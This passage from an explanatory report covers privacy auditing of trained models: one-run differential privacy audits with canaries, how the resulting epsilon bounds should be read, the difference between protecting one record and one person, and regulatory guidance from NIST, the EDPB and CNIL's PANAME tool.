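With δ at zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that, because the coin flips are independent, the total number of correct guesses can be treated almost as if each guess came from a separate training run, as long as δ is small. For example, if 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the simplest estimate of ε is ln(900 / 100), or 2.2. After allowing for luck, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 2.0.

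The researchers tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 5,000 canaries. They used the artificial gradients described above and observed every training step. The table compares their results with the best bounds that Jagielski and colleagues obtained on Fashion-MNIST from hundreds of models.

| Proved epsilon | Crafted records, random starting weights | Crafted records, fixed starting weights | One run with artificial gradients |
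|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 3.5 |

The one-run audit gave higher bounds than the audits that used hundreds of runs mainly because its auditor had more power. The confidence levels also differ (95% for the one-run audit and 99% for the others). At a proved epsilon of 8, the one-run audit lowered the classifier's accuracy on new images from 78% to 76%.

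The method worked much less well when the auditor could plant only real images and see only the final model. The auditor then needed enough canaries to limit the role of luck, but not so many that the model could not memorise them all. Adding ordinary training data also weakened this version considerably, though it made no difference when the auditor used artificial gradients. A company that tests a finished model from outside also sees only the final model, so a low bound from its test may reflect a weak audit.

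Steinke and colleagues also tried different numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which makes the true confidence somewhat lower than the stated 95%. They note that an auditor can avoid this by choosing the number of guesses on separate data.

The bound can also fall well below the true epsilon even when the attack is as good as possible. In an idealised test with 100,000 canaries, Steinke and colleagues added normally distributed noise directly to each canary's membership. The exact epsilon was 4.38 for a δ of 0.00001, but the best bound their method could give was 2.68, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Making more guesses would have lowered the accuracy, and making fewer would have left more room for luck. The method also has to allow for a training procedure that usually reveals little but occasionally exposes many canaries at once. Allowing for this multiplies the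 effect of δ by hundreds or thousands, although real training procedures probably do not behave that way.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have narrowed the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* confirmed early in 2025 that no choice of settings makes the original method exact for normally distributed noise. By September, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* had reported lower bounds from a single run that matched the true value. It replaces the single epsilon and delta pair with f-DP, a form of differential privacy that caps the TPR at every FPR. The auditor also no longer has to choose between making more guesses and making more accurate ones.

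The original audit is also weakened by ranking all canaries on one scale, although some are naturally easier than others. A single run provides no shadow models to correct for this, so *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses Bertran and colleagues' quantile-regression attack, which needs none. The change significantly raised the lower bounds for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DP-SGD.

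The original method also loses information by reducing each score to "in" or "out", since a canary that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one far above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. When the auditor can observe every step of DP-SGD, the suitably scaled sum of the scores is close to normally distributed, which gives a tighter bound from the same run.

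These improvements make an audit better at finding leakage, but its result is still only a minimum for the true leakage. Audits with artificial gradients also test the training procedure rather than the risk to the people in the data. They can show that a proven limit on leakage could not be much lower, but not which patients are exposed or by how much. Finding that out requires record-level scores like those of Knolle and colleagues.

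### What a proof adds

A proof of differential privacy limits how much any attack can learn about a single record, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For DP-SGD, the proof relies on capping each record's gradient and adding noise. At each step, the developer calculates the gradient of every record in a random batch and shrinks any gradient longer than the cap down to the cap. With a cap of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The developer then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the cap, and uses the result to update the weights. The proof bounds how much one step can reveal about any one record, then combines the bounds for all the steps.

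The proved epsilon also depends on the method of proof. Nasr and colleagues note that adding up the limits gives an epsilon far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, while later methods prove a value below 10 for the same algorithm. A better proof could therefore lower an existing model's epsilon without changing the model itself. The audit and the proof match at an epsilon of 2, which suggests that proofs can't improve much further if the attacker has every power the proof allows.

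An audit can also reveal a mistake. If a developer claims an epsilon of 1 and a valid audit gives a lower bound of 3, the proof or the code is probably wrong. At 95% confidence, up to one audit in twenty could give too high a bound by chance, so the auditor should repeat a surprising result. A lower bound of 0.1, however, does not confirm a claimed epsilon of 1, because a weak attack would produce the same result.

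The main drawback of the guarantee is lower accuracy. Steinke and colleagues' unaudited classifier correctly classified 78% of new CIFAR-10 images at an epsilon of 8, compared with 94.5% for Aerni and colleagues' undefended classifier. The two had different designs, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

For some tasks, no defence can provide both privacy and full accuracy. Gaucher and colleagues study a simple one, publishing the averages of many measurements across a group of people. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10,000 independent measurements, and every measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The plain averages would typically be wrong by about 0.03, while a differentially private method with an epsilon of 0.1 can achieve an error of roughly 0.1. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if a method's error is much smaller than 0.1, however it adds noise, an attacker who knows the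 population's true averages can with high probability identify at least one member, while keeping a false positive rate of at most 1 in 2,000.

### What a large epsilon still permits

The smaller the epsilon in a privacy proof, the stronger the guarantee. The next table shows the most any attacker could achieve, assuming δ is zero and records are independent. The last column is for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a person is a member.

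| Proved epsilon | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

A proof that training is differentially private with an epsilon of 4 would rule out LiRA's result on the undefended CIFAR-10 models, where the attack identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. With a proved epsilon of 1, an attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that a record was in the training data would still put the chance below 3% after seeing the model. At an epsilon of 8, an attacker could in principle identify nearly every member with very few false alarms.

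Developers still use large values of epsilon because they make models more accurate. Nasr and colleagues describe researchers training with guarantees so weak that they are "essentially vacuous", in the hope that actual privacy is much better. One earlier paper suggested that a language model with an epsilon of 100,000 might be safe in practice. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from failed attacks, as it did for Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD models, and not from the proof.

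### One record or one person?

An epsilon also means little until the developer states what it protects, such as one record or all of one person's data. The usual definition compares two datasets that differ in one record, and this protects all of a person's data only if they contributed one record. The two units are easy to mix up. The introduction to Steinke and colleagues' paper defines differential privacy by adding or removing "one person's data", while its formal definition adds or removes one element of the dataset.

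If a guarantee protects each record with an epsilon of ε, it protects a person with k records only with an epsilon of k × ε. Patients in EMBED, the mammogram dataset, have an average of about 18 images each. If a developer protected each image with an epsilon of 0.1, no attacker could exceed 52.5% balanced accuracy on a single image. For a patient with 18 images, epsilon would be 1.8 and the limit would be about 86%. The small allowance δ would also grow, from 0.00001 to about 0.0005. With an epsilon of 1 per image, the patient's epsilon would be 18, which is no protection in practice. This is why Knolle and colleagues recommend protecting all of a patient's records together.

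An audit needs to test the same unit that the privacy guarantee protects. To test protection for whole patients, the auditor should flip one coin per patient and include or leave out all of that patient's records together. An audit that uses single images as canaries would miss any leakage that builds up across a patient's images.

### What official bodies ask for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-226, which gives guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees rather than attack scores. NIST places epsilon and the unit of privacy at the top of a pyramid, above other requirements including the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the data. A failure at a lower level can undermine everything above it, so a small epsilon offers little protection if the code is wrong or someone can steal the original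 records.

In the European Union, the question is often whether a model counts as anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous models. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain such data through queries. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The standard does not set a passing score for membership inference or a maximum epsilon.

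According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, the opinion means in practice that developers cannot presume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For the model to fall outside the GDPR, they need a documented analysis, which in most cases includes tests that try to extract data. The summary misprints the opinion's number as 08/2024.

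Many companies have found such tests hard to run. *PANAME*, a project page from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists three obstacles: the academic literature is scattered, research code needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no common framework. CNIL started the PANAME project (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) in June 2025 to make the tests cheaper and more uniform (CNIL, 2026). Its partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a research programme led by the institute Inria.

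The partners released the first version on 7 December 2026, after about thirty volunteer companies had tried it, according to Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. The open-source library guides a tester through five steps: connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and producing a report. Besides membership inference, it can try to reconstruct training data or infer a person's missing attributes, with or without access to the model's internals.

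A shared tool should make results easier to compare and make it harder for developers to choose a conveniently weak test. Developers still need suitable non-members, strong attacks and a check on individual records. The partners caution that a negative result cannot definitively rule out leakage, and Data Governance Signal advises developers to record it as one input to a risk assessment, not as proof of anonymity.
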